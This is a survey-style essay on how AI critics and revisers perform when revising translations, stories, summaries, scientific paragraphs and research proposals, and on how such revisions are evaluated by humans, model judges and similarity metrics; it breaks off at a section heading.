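Feedback is more useful when it contains something the reviser doesn't know. In *Diagnose, Then Repair* (Wang and Wu, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 marked errors in translations for online shopping, and a second model corrected only those errors. For English–German, revision from basic error marks raised the COMET score from 86.4 to 86.5, and a fuller description of error types with stricter rules for suggesting corrections raised it to 86.6. When Claude could also consult similar sentences from the company's stock of good translations, the score rose to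 89.9.

The company's translations could show the critic which terms and style to ask for. This fits the RefineBench result, where models improved greatly once they knew what the examiners wanted. But Wang and Wu did not test a plain request or have people judge the revisions, and their two automatic measures sometimes disagreed. For English–Italian, the best reviser gained 3.7 points on the measure that compares a translation with a human one but lost 1.7 on the measure that compares it only with the source. The revisions may have come closer to the company's preferred wording without being better translations.

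Better error marks may not help human post-editors much either. *QE4PE* (2025) gave professionals translations with suspected errors highlighted and found only limited gains from human highlights over automatic ones. Developers have not settled on one kind of feedback. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes training a translation model on corrections both with and without marked errors.

### Revising translations that were already good

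Most of these experiments start from faulty drafts, so they don't measure what a reviser does to a good one. Ki and Carpuat also tested 200 translations in which annotators had found no errors. Given a plain request, the smaller Llama model lowered the COMET score from 0.88 to 0.84 for English–German and from 0.92 to 0.85 for English–Russian. The larger, 13-billion-parameter model lowered it by at most 0.01 for these pairs.

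This damage can cancel out the benefit of revision. For English–Russian, the smaller model, given a plain request, raised scores by 0.04 on faulty drafts and lowered them by 0.07 on good ones. Having it revise every draft would raise the average score only if more than about 64% of the drafts were faulty. The larger model gained 0.06 and lost 0.01, so its threshold is about 14%. These figures are rough, and COMET may penalise harmless changes of wording. Only a human comparison could rule that out.

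Newer models can also rewrite far more than a person would. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human post-editors changed 52% of the segments in human drafts, while models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families changed 87% to 99%. Many of those changes may be harmless, but a weak reviser can make a translation much worse. When Tan and colleagues had the small model Qwen2.5-14B revise DeepSeek-V3's translations, a model judge's score fell from 85.7 to 75.9. When DeepSeek-V3 revised Qwen2.5-14B's translations, the score rose from 64.8 to 83.1. In both cases, revision moved the text towards the quality the reviser could produce itself.

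Some models have the opposite problem and leave faulty text alone. In tests on English–Sinhala translation, *Confident but Wrong* (2026) found that a Gemma model copied 71.5% of drafts unchanged and an older translation model copied 48%. The older model edited more drafts but succeeded less often, in 2.5% of cases compared with 4% for Gemma.

To discourage needless edits, the 2025 competition at WMT, an annual machine translation conference, gave entrants drafts with marked errors and quality scores and asked them to correct the drafts with as few changes as possible. WMT (2025) measured the gain in quality divided by the amount of text changed, and included a baseline that left every draft as it was. On this ratio, a reviser that gains 2 points by changing 10% of the words scores better than one that gains 3 points by changing half of them. However, a reviser could also score well by correcting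 one easy error and leaving a serious one. Lavie and colleagues found that minimal editing remained difficult even with the errors marked, and that corrections which raised the quality score often moved the text further from human translations.

Another approach, which *LangMark* (2025) describes in earlier work by others, is to estimate a draft translation's quality first and use a threshold to decide whether to revise it. This protects good drafts only if the estimate is reliable, but automatic systems in the WMT competition still struggled to locate errors and judge their severity.

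## Checking the critic's advice as well as the edit

When GPT-4 corrected translations from its own list of proposed edits, it sometimes skipped a proposal that would have introduced a mistake. To explain such a case, annotators have to ask whether the advice was sound, as well as whether the reviser followed it and whether the text improved. Advice is sound if the requested change, carried out well, would improve the text.

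In the bridge example, the draft had the wrong bus number, 21 instead of 12, but was right that people could still cross on foot. One critic might ask the reviser to correct the number. Another might misread the newspaper report and ask the reviser to say that people on foot can't cross.

| Request | Sound? | What the reviser does | Followed? | Better? | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
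| Change 21 to 12 | Yes | Changes it | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| Change 21 to 12 | Yes | Leaves 21 | No | No | Reviser |
| Change 21 to 12 | Yes | Changes it, but drops the crossing on foot | Yes | No | Reviser |
| Say nobody can cross on foot | No | Says so | Yes | No | Critic |
| Say nobody can cross on foot | No | Ignores the request | No | No | Critic |

Evaluators will say that the edit did not follow the feedback and the text is no better, whether the reviser ignored the critic's correct bus number or its false claim about pedestrians. But the developer should replace the reviser in the first case and the critic in the second.

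A request improves the text only if it is sound, the reviser carries it out, and the edit does no other damage. Annotators in *Seq@K* (2026) found that many revisions satisfied every request but still failed because they broke something that had been right. Suppose 60% of requests are sound, the reviser carries out 95% of those, and 90% of the resulting edits improve the text. Then 51% of all requests are sound and lead to an improvement (0.60 × 0.95 × 0.90). A perfect reviser would raise this to 60%, and a perfect critic would raise it to 86%.

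### Bad advice that did no harm

A reviser can hide a poor critic, as an experiment with mathematics problems shows. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers. A critic that did not see the correct answers then accepted or rejected each solution and explained its rejections. The solver could revise each rejected solution once. The critic was either the same model or gpt-oss-20b, which is from a different family.

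| | Same model as critic | gpt-oss-20b as critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
| Wrong answers made right | 9 | 12 |
| Right answers made wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong answers replaced by other wrong ones | 23 | 12 |
| Rejected answers left unchanged | 24 | 4 |
| Final answers correct | 58 | 64 |

The solver's own criticism mistakenly rejected 18 right answers, but did little damage because the solver kept 15 of them and changed only three, all to wrong answers. If it had also changed the other 15 to wrong answers, only 43 final answers would have been correct, fewer than the 52 it had without any criticism.

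In 23 cases, the critic correctly rejected a wrong answer, but the solver replaced it with another wrong one. Even an answer key can't show why. The critic may have suggested a bad correction, or the solver may have misapplied a good one. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) does count these cases separately from wrong answers that the solver left unchanged.

### Stories damaged on purpose

Prose has no answer key, so Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, made one by damaging stories. They started with 326 short stories, including fables, and made three damaged copies of each:

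- **Repeated translation.** A program translated the story into German and back ten times, which distorted some of the wording.
- **Swapped sentences.** Two neighbouring sentences changed places.
- **Deleted sentence.** One sentence, chosen at random, disappeared.

With the intact originals, this made 1,304 stories. In one of them, a family on holiday wants a group photograph and asks a stranger to take it. The stranger obliges, and the picture becomes the family's favourite. Repeated translation turned "They obliged" into "You hesitated". In the copy with a deleted sentence, the family never asks anyone, so the reader can't tell who obliges.

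The researchers knew what they had damaged, so they knew at least one thing that good feedback should mention. This is only a partial answer key, because an original may have faults of its own and a story can sometimes do without the deleted sentence.

Eight models released between 2022 and 2024 wrote feedback on the stories. Their instructions were to call the text perfect if they found no problems. Three annotators then judged each of 1,920 pieces of feedback. Before seeing a model's feedback, each annotator read the story and wrote their own, so they had already formed a view of its faults. When the feedback made suggestions, the annotators answered these questions, among others:

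- **Soundness.** Would following the suggestions improve the story? The answers "all", "some" and "none" counted as 1, 0.5 and 0.
- **Biggest problem.** Would following them fix the story's biggest problem? An annotator who saw no big problem also scored this as 0.
- **Planted damage.** Do the suggestions match what the researchers changed? For this question, annotators saw the original story too.

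The soundness question above comes from the body of the paper, but the annotators used a form on which they judged whether the feedback addressed a weakness in the story, though the accompanying instructions did mention improvement. An annotator could therefore approve feedback that identified a real weakness but recommended a poor remedy.

The table gives average scores, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03.

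| Critic | Soundness | Biggest problem | Planted damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomz 7B | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Bloomz 176B | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

A list of ten suggestions gets half marks (0.5) whether one of them is bad or nine are, so GPT-4's 0.83 doesn't mean that 83% of its suggestions were sound. Predicting what a reviser would do with the feedback would require annotators to judge each suggestion separately.

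All eight critics scored higher for soundness than for finding the biggest problem. A reviser that followed their advice perfectly would sometimes have improved details and left the biggest problem in place. Newer models may still have this weakness. *SEFORA* (2026) compares models' comments on student essays with instructors' comments, and found that models struggle to produce the comments instructors would emphasise.

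The type of damage also mattered:

| Story | Soundness | Biggest problem | Planted damage | Feedback calling the text perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.63 | 0.49 | n/a | 23% |
| Repeated translation | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 13% |
| Swapped sentences | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 15% |
| Deleted sentence | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 21% |

The models often called a story perfect when it was missing a sentence. When GPT-3.5 called a story perfect, it was right 29% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4 and 52% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model choosing at random would be right 25% of the time, because a quarter of the stories were intact.

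Suggestions were least sound for the intact stories, which had the least to correct. The models' feedback was less likely than the annotators' to report no problems, and it included more requests for style changes, additions and cuts. Some of it criticized stories as unrealistic because the animals talked. A reviser that followed all its feedback would do the most harm with this kind of advice.

In one damaged fable, a bat is caught by a lynx that hates birds and later by a second lynx, which hates mice. The bat tells the second lynx that it is a bird and escapes "once again", but its first escape is missing from the text. The critic mistook the two lynxes for one and complained that the lynx's prey was inconsistent. A reviser that gave both lynxes the same prey would follow this feedback exactly, but it would ruin the fable and leave the first escape missing.

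When the prompt told the models that the text had one problem and challenged them to find it, soundness averaged 0.58, compared with 0.75 when they wrote a list. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since a list can earn half marks for a single good suggestion.

Annotators found soundness hard to judge. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure like kappa that works with any number of annotators, was 0.40 for soundness, 0.33 for the biggest problem, and only 0.15 for whether a story was good as it stood. Nobody revised the stories, so the soundness scores are the annotators' predictions of what the advice would do.

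### Detecting, criticising and correcting factual errors

Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, did have models carry out the advice. Their method corrects factual errors in summaries in three steps:

1. **Detect.** MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, compares each sentence of the summary with the source document. If it flags nothing, the summary stays as it is.
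2. **Critique.** For each flagged sentence, a critic quotes the wrong words, explains the error and suggests a correction.
3. **Refine.** A reviser receives all the feedback and makes as few changes as possible.

GPT-4 and versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B each served as both critic and reviser. The researchers had trained the Llama models on GPT-4's feedback and revisions. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the percentages don't reflect how well current models perform.

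The researchers read 50 revisions by each reviser and checked whether the reviser had fixed each error according to the feedback. The other columns of the table show GPT-4's scores for the factual accuracy of 267 short summaries of media interviews, before and after revision.

| Reviser | Feedback incorporated | Revision more accurate | Same score | Less accurate | Change in rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
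| GPT-4 | 92% | 21% | 78% | 2% | +0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 17% | 82% | 1% | +0.33 |
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 13% | 82% | 4% | +0.15 |

With 50 revisions each, 92% and 96% are too close to tell apart. Llama 2 clearly followed less of the feedback, and its summaries improved least by GPT-4's ratings. But each model revised using feedback it had written itself, so Llama 2's smaller gain could also come from worse advice.

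Llama 3 incorporated nearly all the feedback, yet GPT-4 rated only 17% of its summaries more accurate. About half of the summaries had no flagged sentences and stayed unchanged, so roughly a third of the edited ones improved. The drafts already averaged about 4.5 out of 5, which left little room for higher scores.

Unsound advice may be another reason. Human annotators found errors in only 54% of the sentences that MiniCheck flagged, yet the critic was prompted to explain the error as though every flagged sentence had one. In a sample of 50 pieces of feedback from each critic, GPT-4 suggested no change in 20% of cases, compared with 2% for Llama 3 and 4% for Llama 2. The Llama critics had been trained only on summaries with flagged sentences, which may have taught them always to find a fault. If so, the 96% includes edits that followed bad advice.

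MiniCheck also found only 64% of the errors that people had marked. The Llama 3 critic, which received only the sentences that MiniCheck had flagged, described the same error as the human annotator in 58% of the sentences that people had marked as wrong. GPT-4 did so in 76% when it criticised every sentence without MiniCheck's help. GPT-4 also judged whether the descriptions matched, and the comparison left out false alarms.

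The share of summaries that MiniCheck rated fully accurate rose by 19 to 22 percentage points. This measure is circular because MiniCheck had also selected which sentences to correct. No human annotators judged whether the revisions were more accurate than the drafts.

A further experiment comes closer to isolating the critic's effect by having an untrained Llama 3 revise the same summaries with feedback from different critics. GPT-4's accuracy rating rose by 0.39 with the trained Llama 3 critic and by 0.27 when the untrained model wrote its own feedback. It rose by 0.09 with Shepherd, an existing general-purpose critic, and fell by 0.15 with the larger version of another, SelFee. A small gain or a drop doesn't prove that the advice was bad, because the existing critics often asked for missing details, which might have made the summaries more useful without making them more accurate.

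### Why Self-Refine failed when it did

In the 2023 Self-Refine experiments, each model criticised and revised its own drafts. Madaan and colleagues judged the results themselves, comparing a first draft with the final version without knowing which was which and choosing the one that better fitted the task. The table covers 150 examples per task.

| Task | Final version preferred | Draft preferred | No preference | Win rate |
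|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a review with the opposite sentiment | 75% | 21% | 4% | 77% |
| Inventing an acronym | 45% | 12% | 43% | 66% |
| Replying in a conversation | 48% | 20% | 33% | 64% |

The final replies were generally more elaborate than the drafts, so judges who had designed the method could often have guessed which was which. For replies, the model also scored its own revisions and submitted the best one, so some of the gain may come from selection.

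These comparisons did not include revision without feedback, but a separate test scored by GPT-4 did. Acronyms scored 48.0 when the model revised without feedback, 54.0 with generic feedback and 56.4 with specific feedback, so most of the gain came from having any feedback at all. For rewriting reviews, the scores were 0, 31.2 and 43.2, so specific feedback added much more there.

To find out why revisions failed, Madaan and colleagues read 35 successes and 35 failures from programming and mathematics tasks. In 33% of the failures, the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it suggested an unsuitable correction. The reviser misapplied good feedback in only 6%, or about two cases. In a sample this small, the true share of failures caused by the reviser could be as high as 19%, but the critic was clearly the main problem. In 33% of the successes, the reviser fixed the fault even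 though the feedback was partly wrong.

Madaan and colleagues put more of the blame on the reviser in their analysis of conversational replies, the only prose they examined this way. The reviser ignored good feedback in 25% of cases and introduced a new problem in 20%. The critic gave incorrect feedback in 25% of cases and feedback too generic to help in 30%. These categories overlap, and the researchers did not report how often each led to a bad reply.

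### Separating the critic from the reviser

When the feedback is known to be correct, as in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, any failure comes from the reviser. In that paper's tasks, such as writing a text of an exact length, 58% to 80% of the failures ended with the reviser repeating an earlier output or cycling through several of them.

A second attempt at the revision can help show whether the advice was sound. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), which studies models that build web pages, describes a revision that failed and a second one, based on the same critique, that passed. The advice must have been good enough, so the fault lay with the first attempt. In another case, the critic correctly noticed that a page didn't show whether a user had liked an item, but the reviser confused this with the total number of likes and broke a working counter.

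Another approach is to keep the draft and reviser the same and change only the advice. In *FeedEval*, Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) had GPT-5.1 write eight pieces of feedback on each aspect of a student essay. Small models trained to judge feedback picked the best and the worst, and another small model revised the essay twice, once with each. Three education experts rated the feedback picked as best 4.67 out of 5 for usefulness and the feedback picked as worst 1.30. They also compared 300 pairs of revised essays and preferred the one based on the better feedback 70.3% of the time.

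This is good evidence that sound advice leads to better prose, although the same experts judged both the feedback and the essays. Chu and colleagues did not measure whether the model followed the advice, so in the other 29.7% of pairs, it may have ignored the better feedback or carried it out badly.

None of these studies published all three judgements for the same pieces of prose, which limits what each can attribute to the critic:

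| Study | What it attributes to the critic | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | Missed damage, wrong suggestions and undeserved praise | Whether following the advice would have improved the stories |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Differences in automatic accuracy scores when only the critic changed | Whether people would find the revisions more accurate, and how often revisers obeyed false alarms |
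| Madaan and colleagues | Most of the 35 failures in programming and mathematics | How many failures in prose came from the critic |
| Chu and colleagues | Better essays from better feedback | Why the worse feedback sometimes led to the better essay |

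## Scientific paragraphs: instruction followed, revision acceptable, revision preferred

Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision*, asked ten researchers to evaluate model revisions of paragraphs from scientific articles. The researchers judged whether each revision followed its instruction, whether it was good enough to replace the original, and which of two revisions was better.

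The 258 paragraphs came from *ParaRev* (2025), an earlier dataset by the same group that pairs paragraphs with their authors' later versions. From about 1.9 million changed paragraphs, the group kept 48,203 that the authors had revised substantially, beyond small grammar fixes. Each of the 258 had two instructions, making 516 tasks. Six models carried out every task, producing 3,096 revisions in 1,548 pairs. Five were chat models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 in two sizes, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o). The sixth, CoEdIT-XL, is an older model trained specifically to edit text. All six were prompted to make only the changes specified in the instruction.

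### The questions, and why "yes" has two versions

Jourdan and colleagues later gave model judges a form based on the human one. It reads:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| "Did model A address the instruction?" (and the same for B) | "Yes strictly", "Yes with additional modifications", "No" |
| "Is model A revision acceptable?" (and the same for B) | "Yes", "No" |
| "Which model proposed the best revision?" | "A", "B", "Both" for a real tie, "None" if neither is acceptable |

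The form explicitly separates the three questions. A revision gets "Yes strictly" if it matches the instruction, even if it is badly written. It is acceptable if it should replace the original paragraph in the article, so this question comes closest to measuring whether the revision is better than the draft. The last question compares two revisions, and the preferred one could still be worse than the draft.

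Suppose an author asks a model to shorten the second sentence of a paragraph, and the model does so but also rewrites the fourth. If the only options are yes and no, one annotator might say yes because the second sentence is shorter, and another might say no because the model was told to leave the rest alone. "Yes with additional modifications" means that the model followed the instruction but also made other changes. Those changes matter in a scientific article because a new word can alter a claim, so the author has to check every change.

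However, this answer requires only that some of the changes meet the instruction. It therefore covers both a revision that did everything asked and more, and one that did half of what was asked and made other changes. A revision that did half and nothing else does not clearly fit any answer on the form.

Pairs of researchers judged the same 129 pairs of revisions. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.54 for whether a revision followed the instruction, 0.55 for whether it was acceptable and 0.33 for which revision was better. So the researchers agreed about as well on whether a revision was acceptable as on following the instruction, but less well when choosing between two revisions, which might both be good. With 129 pairs, each kappa could be off by roughly 0.15. The researchers who agreed most went on to judge the remaining revisions, and a different group might agree less.

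### What separated the two revisions

Jourdan and colleagues sorted the pairs by the first question that distinguished the two revisions. The last row of the table shows the remainder of the 1,548 pairs.

| What separated the revisions | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only one followed the instruction | 530 | 34% |
| Both followed it, but only one was acceptable | 214 | 14% |
| Both were acceptable, but one was preferred | 575 | 37% |
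| None of these | 229 | 15% |

In each of the 214 pairs, one revision followed the instruction but produced a paragraph that a researcher would not have put in the article. An evaluation that measured only whether revisions followed the instruction would score both the same. The instruction alone can't explain the poor revision, because another model followed the same instruction and produced an acceptable paragraph. As with the web pages that passed on a second attempt, the problem lies mainly with the reviser.

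Of the 229 remaining pairs, 225 are ties, which make up 14.5% of people's overall verdicts. A tie can mean that both revisions were equally good or that both failed, and the counts don't separate these cases. A pair in which both revisions followed the instruction and neither was acceptable would be strong evidence that following the instruction is not enough, but the 214 don't include such pairs.

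The counts also leave out part of the 530 pairs. The revision that followed the instruction may have been unacceptable and the one that ignored it acceptable. If both kinds of yes count as following, at least 8% of the revisions that followed the instruction were unacceptable (214 of at most 2,566), and the true share could be as high as 47%. Jourdan and colleagues collected the answers needed to calculate it, but neither the main results nor the appendices cross-tabulate the answers about following and acceptability.

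The split also depends heavily on CoEdIT-XL. People preferred the other revision in 424 of its 516 pairs and CoEdIT-XL's in only 17. If CoEdIT-XL lost mostly because it didn't follow the instruction, those losses would account for most of the 530 pairs. Differences in acceptability and preference would then matter far more among the five chat models than differences in following the instruction.

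### Model judges: good on following, weak on quality

The five chat models also served as judges. In the 530 pairs where only one revision had followed the instruction, they chose the same revision as people 82.1% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. When both revisions had followed the instruction but only one was acceptable, the models did worse than simple measures of similarity to the author's version. When both were acceptable, no automatic method agreed well with people.

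The appendices show how often the judges matched people's answers about individual revisions. In the table, "followed" counts the two kinds of yes as the same answer, while "followed, with extras separate" requires the judge to choose the same kind of yes as people did.

| Judge | Followed | Followed, with extras separate | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 67.0% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.3% | 62.3% | 76.0% |
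| Llama 3 70B | 82.1% | 66.7% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.2% | 45.4% | 72.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.3% | 59.0% | 62.6% |

The judges often recognised that a model had carried out the instruction but disagreed with people about whether it had also changed something else. Developers therefore can't rely on these judges to catch unrequested changes.

At least 530 of the 3,096 revisions did not follow the instruction, so a judge that always said yes would be right at most 83% of the time. If those 530 were also unacceptable, the same judge would be right at most 76% of the time on acceptability. GPT-4o's scores are barely above these figures. The result for the 530 pairs is better evidence that judges can recognise when a revision follows the instruction, because the judge had to tell two revisions apart. But it may have done so partly by recognising CoEdIT-XL's poor revisions.

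One reason for the disagreement about quality is that the judges seemed to like heavy editing. The table shows how often each model's revision won outright. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the revision.

| Reviser | Preferred by people | Preferred by model judges | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 51% | 197 |
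| Llama 3 70B | 54% | 59% | 235 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 51% | 175 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 59% | 270 |
| Mistral 7B | 43% | 65% | 343 |
| CoEdIT-XL | 3% | 6% | 191 |

Mistral 7B changed the most text. The judges ranked it first, while people ranked it last among the chat models. Five models are too few to rule out explanations other than a preference for heavy editing, but such a preference would be a serious flaw when the reviser's task is to change only what the author asked for. Jourdan and colleagues found no sign that judges favoured their own revisions.

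The order of the texts also affected some judges. Mistral 7B chose the revision shown first 82% of the time, while people chose the first 44% of the time and the second 41%. The judges declared a tie in only 0.1% to 6.3% of pairs.

These judges are old, but newer studies also find that agreement depends on how narrow the question is. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), models predicted what edit a user would ask for next, and a judge decided whether the predicted request would lead to the same edit as the real one. The judge agreed with a person on 93 of 100 pairs (kappa 0.86). In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), judges chose the better of two grammar corrections. A judge panel matched the human consensus in 77.4% of cases when its three votes agreed and 57.9% when they were split, so a split vote is a useful warning. People preferred full rewrites to lighter corrections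 more often than the judges did (83.3% against 66.7%). This comparison covers only about a dozen pairs, but it suggests that not all model judges choose heavy edits more often than people do.

Whether a text followed an instruction can also be hard to judge. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a judge agreed with people less on instruction following than on fluency. Given the prompt "Explain a belief", one model defined "belief". The judge counted this as following the instruction, but people expected the model to explain a particular belief. After the researchers accounted for 176 mismatches of this general kind, agreement was close to that on the other questions. Annotators and judges need the same definition of following an instruction before anyone can compare their answers.

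### Why leaving the draft alone can score well

Before model judges became common, researchers usually scored a revision by its similarity to a reference text, here the author's own revision. Authors keep most of what they wrote, so an unchanged paragraph can score higher than one that a model improved in its own way, which loses some of the words the author kept.

Suppose the instruction is to make this sentence more concise:

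- **Draft.** In this paper we do a study of how the size of the dataset affects the accuracy.
- **Author's revision.** In this paper we study how the size of the dataset affects the accuracy.
- **Model's revision.** We study how dataset size affects accuracy.

ROUGE-L is a common measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. The score is usually twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in the two texts.

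| Text compared with the author's revision | Words | Shared sequence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, unchanged | 17 | 14 | 2 × 14 / (17 + 14) = 0.90 |
| Model's revision | 7 | 6 | 2 × 6 / (7 + 14) = 0.57 |

The unchanged draft scores far higher than a revision that follows the instruction well. Jourdan and colleagues found the same problem in real paragraphs, where unrevised text often scored higher than text with useful changes. Overall, ROUGE-L agreed with people's choices no better than chance (kappa −0.01). BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words rather than their spelling, did little better (kappa 0.03).

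Two other measures, SARI and GLEU, also use the draft and penalise a reviser for keeping text that the author changed. Their kappas were 0.07 and 0.14, compared with an average of 0.25 for the model judges. None of these kappas is high enough to justify replacing human annotators.

However, similarity measures beat the model judges on the 214 pairs where both revisions followed the instruction. Jourdan and colleagues suggest this is because the author's version shows what a correct revision should contain. Another possible reason is that similarity measures favor revisions that change less. When both revisions follow the instruction, the unacceptable one may be the one that changed too much, which is the kind the judges tended to prefer.

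Showing the judges the author's version made almost no difference to their overall accuracy (0.494 with it and 0.496 without). Jourdan and colleagues recommend combining several methods: a small model to judge whether the revision followed the instruction, SARI and GLEU to measure similarity to the author's version, and ParaPLUIE to check that the meaning is preserved. ParaPLUIE measures how strongly a small model favours the answer "yes" when asked whether two texts are paraphrases. It was the best of the weak methods when both revisions were acceptable.

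A reference can also make the two questions harder to separate if it influences the instruction. *RAVEL* (2026) creates revision tasks by showing a model the draft and an ideal human version, then prompting it for suggestions that don't mention the ideal version. Following those suggestions moves the draft towards the reference, so a similarity score would mostly measure whether the reviser followed the instruction. On the earlier dataset, Jourdan and colleagues found that detailed instructions produced better revisions than general ones on every measure they used, whereas a plain request often did better in the translation studies. The same concern applies to their result, because an instruction that hints at what the author changed will raise any score that compares the revision with the author's version, whether or not readers prefer the revision.

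### XtraGPT: four ratings for each revision

Instead of comparing revisions in pairs, annotators can rate each one separately. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *XtraGPT*, trained models of several sizes to revise passages in research papers, using 140,000 requests and revisions written by GPT-4o mini. Three annotators with research backgrounds then rated XtraGPT's revisions from 1 to 5 on four scales:

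- **Instruction following.** Did the revision do what the request asked?
- **Improvement against criteria.** Did it improve the passage by the standards for that section of a paper, such as a clear statement of the research problem in the introduction?
- **Use of context.** Did it draw appropriately on the selected passage?
- **Acceptance.** Would the user adopt it in place of the original?

The annotators covered five, three and five papers, with 20 requests per paper. The last two columns show the average ratings for revisions by two other models.

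| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | XtraGPT average | GPT-4o mini | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 3.25 | 3.99 | 4.09 | 3.78 | 3.81 | 3.84 |
| Improvement against criteria | 3.34 | 3.70 | 4.09 | 3.71 | 3.75 | 3.76 |
| Use of context | 2.80 | 3.40 | 4.06 | 3.42 | 3.31 | 3.40 |
| Acceptance | 2.46 | 3.23 | 4.01 | 3.23 | 3.04 | 3.25 |

The per-paper totals in the appendix put the first annotator's rating of instruction following at 3.45, not 3.25, which would raise XtraGPT's average from 3.78 to 3.84.

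All three annotators rated revisions higher for following the instruction than for acceptance, but the gap was at least 0.8 points for the first annotator and only 0.08 for the third. The two scales have different labels, so the gap doesn't show what share of revisions followed the instruction but were still unacceptable. To show that, Chen and colleagues would have to report how often a revision scored 4 or 5 for following the instruction and 3 or less for acceptance.

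Separate ratings can show whether a revision is good enough to use, which a choice between two revisions can't. When a model judge compared the 7-billion-parameter XtraGPT with the model it was built from, XtraGPT won about 59% of the time after an adjustment for length. That win rate doesn't show whether either model's revisions are worth using. The average acceptance rating of 3.23 suggests caution, since 3 means a revision is neutral or slightly better and adoption is uncertain, and 4 means most users would probably adopt it.

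Two models can also get similar ratings for following requests but different ratings for the quality of their revisions. XtraGPT and GPT-4o mini scored almost the same for following, but XtraGPT scored 0.19 points higher for acceptance. However, about three quarters of that difference comes from the third annotator, and the first annotator gave both models the same acceptance score of 2.46.

The annotators came from different fields and worked on different numbers of papers. Their average acceptance ratings for XtraGPT range from 2.46 to 4.01, and without an agreement statistic we can't tell whether the third annotator was more generous or read better revisions. Pairwise choices avoid this problem because a generous annotator still has to pick one text. They also force a decision between texts with nearly equal ratings. When Jourdan and colleagues had model judges rate revisions individually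 from 1 to 5, the five chat models' averages all fell between 4.74 and 4.82.

Some studies ask people both to rate texts separately and to choose between them. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three people rated 200 individual edits for qualities such as fluency and preserved meaning, and evaluators also compared whole revised arguments. Agreement on the ratings was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33), so separate ratings are not guaranteed to be more consistent than choices between texts.

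The wording of a scale can combine the two questions again. On XtraGPT's criteria scale, a revision scores 3 if it follows the criteria without improving the passage much, and 5 if it follows them strictly and improves the passage significantly. A revision that improves the passage in some other way has no clear score. On the acceptance scale, 1 means clearly worse than the original and 2 means slightly better but with major flaws, so annotators have no score for a revision that is slightly worse.

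The context scale has a different problem, because it gives the top score to a revision that stays strictly within the selected passage. In one published example, the user asks which specific results to include in a summary of a system called HARL, but the selected passage contains no numbers. The revision adds two results, a 22% improvement in performance and a search 4.3 times as fast. XtraGPT can meet the request only by going outside the passage, which the scale discourages. The model judge, however, was instructed to give slightly more credit for using information from elsewhere, so people and the judge were measuring different things.

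Another published example, which Chen and colleagues present as a success, shows why annotators need to check a revision against the request and against the draft separately. The user asks how to summarise a method's innovations and how much it improved results, "for example improve how many percent on which task". XtraGPT's revision explains the innovations at greater length but gives no percentages. It also drops the draft's statement that experiments on real data had shown the method to be superior, so it says less than the draft about the improvement the user asked about.

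Chen and colleagues also used an automated reviewer to score 54 whole papers before and after revision. The average rating rose from 6.08 to 6.73 out of 10. The reviewer was 70.6% accurate at predicting whether a conference had accepted the original papers, but the published figures imply that about 37% were accepted, so predicting rejection every time would have been about 63% accurate. No other model revised the same papers for comparison, so we can't tell from the rise what XtraGPT's training added.

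## Research proposals revised to credit earlier work

Every revision in *RINI* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had the same purpose, whereas each of Jourdan and colleagues' 516 revision tasks had its own instruction. Each draft was a research proposal that might claim an earlier paper's method as new, and the reviser had to credit that paper while keeping the research plan. Because there was only one kind of request, the researchers could define in detail what counted as following it and what counted as a good result.

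One of their examples is a system that searches for outside information only when its confidence in its answer is low. Suppose an earlier paper, cited as [1], already describes this trigger and a controller that adjusts it. The three responses below are theirs, but the wording is invented.

| Wording of the proposal | Acknowledges the paper? | Credits it for the trigger? | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
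| Like [1], we study when to search. We introduce a system that searches only when it is unsure. | Yes | No | Claims the trigger as new |
| We search only when the system is unsure, as in [1]. Our new contribution is a controller that adjusts the trigger. | Yes | Yes | Claims the controller as new |
| We search only when the system is unsure, as in [1], and test which controller settings work best. | Yes | Yes | None |

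### Acknowledging a paper without crediting it

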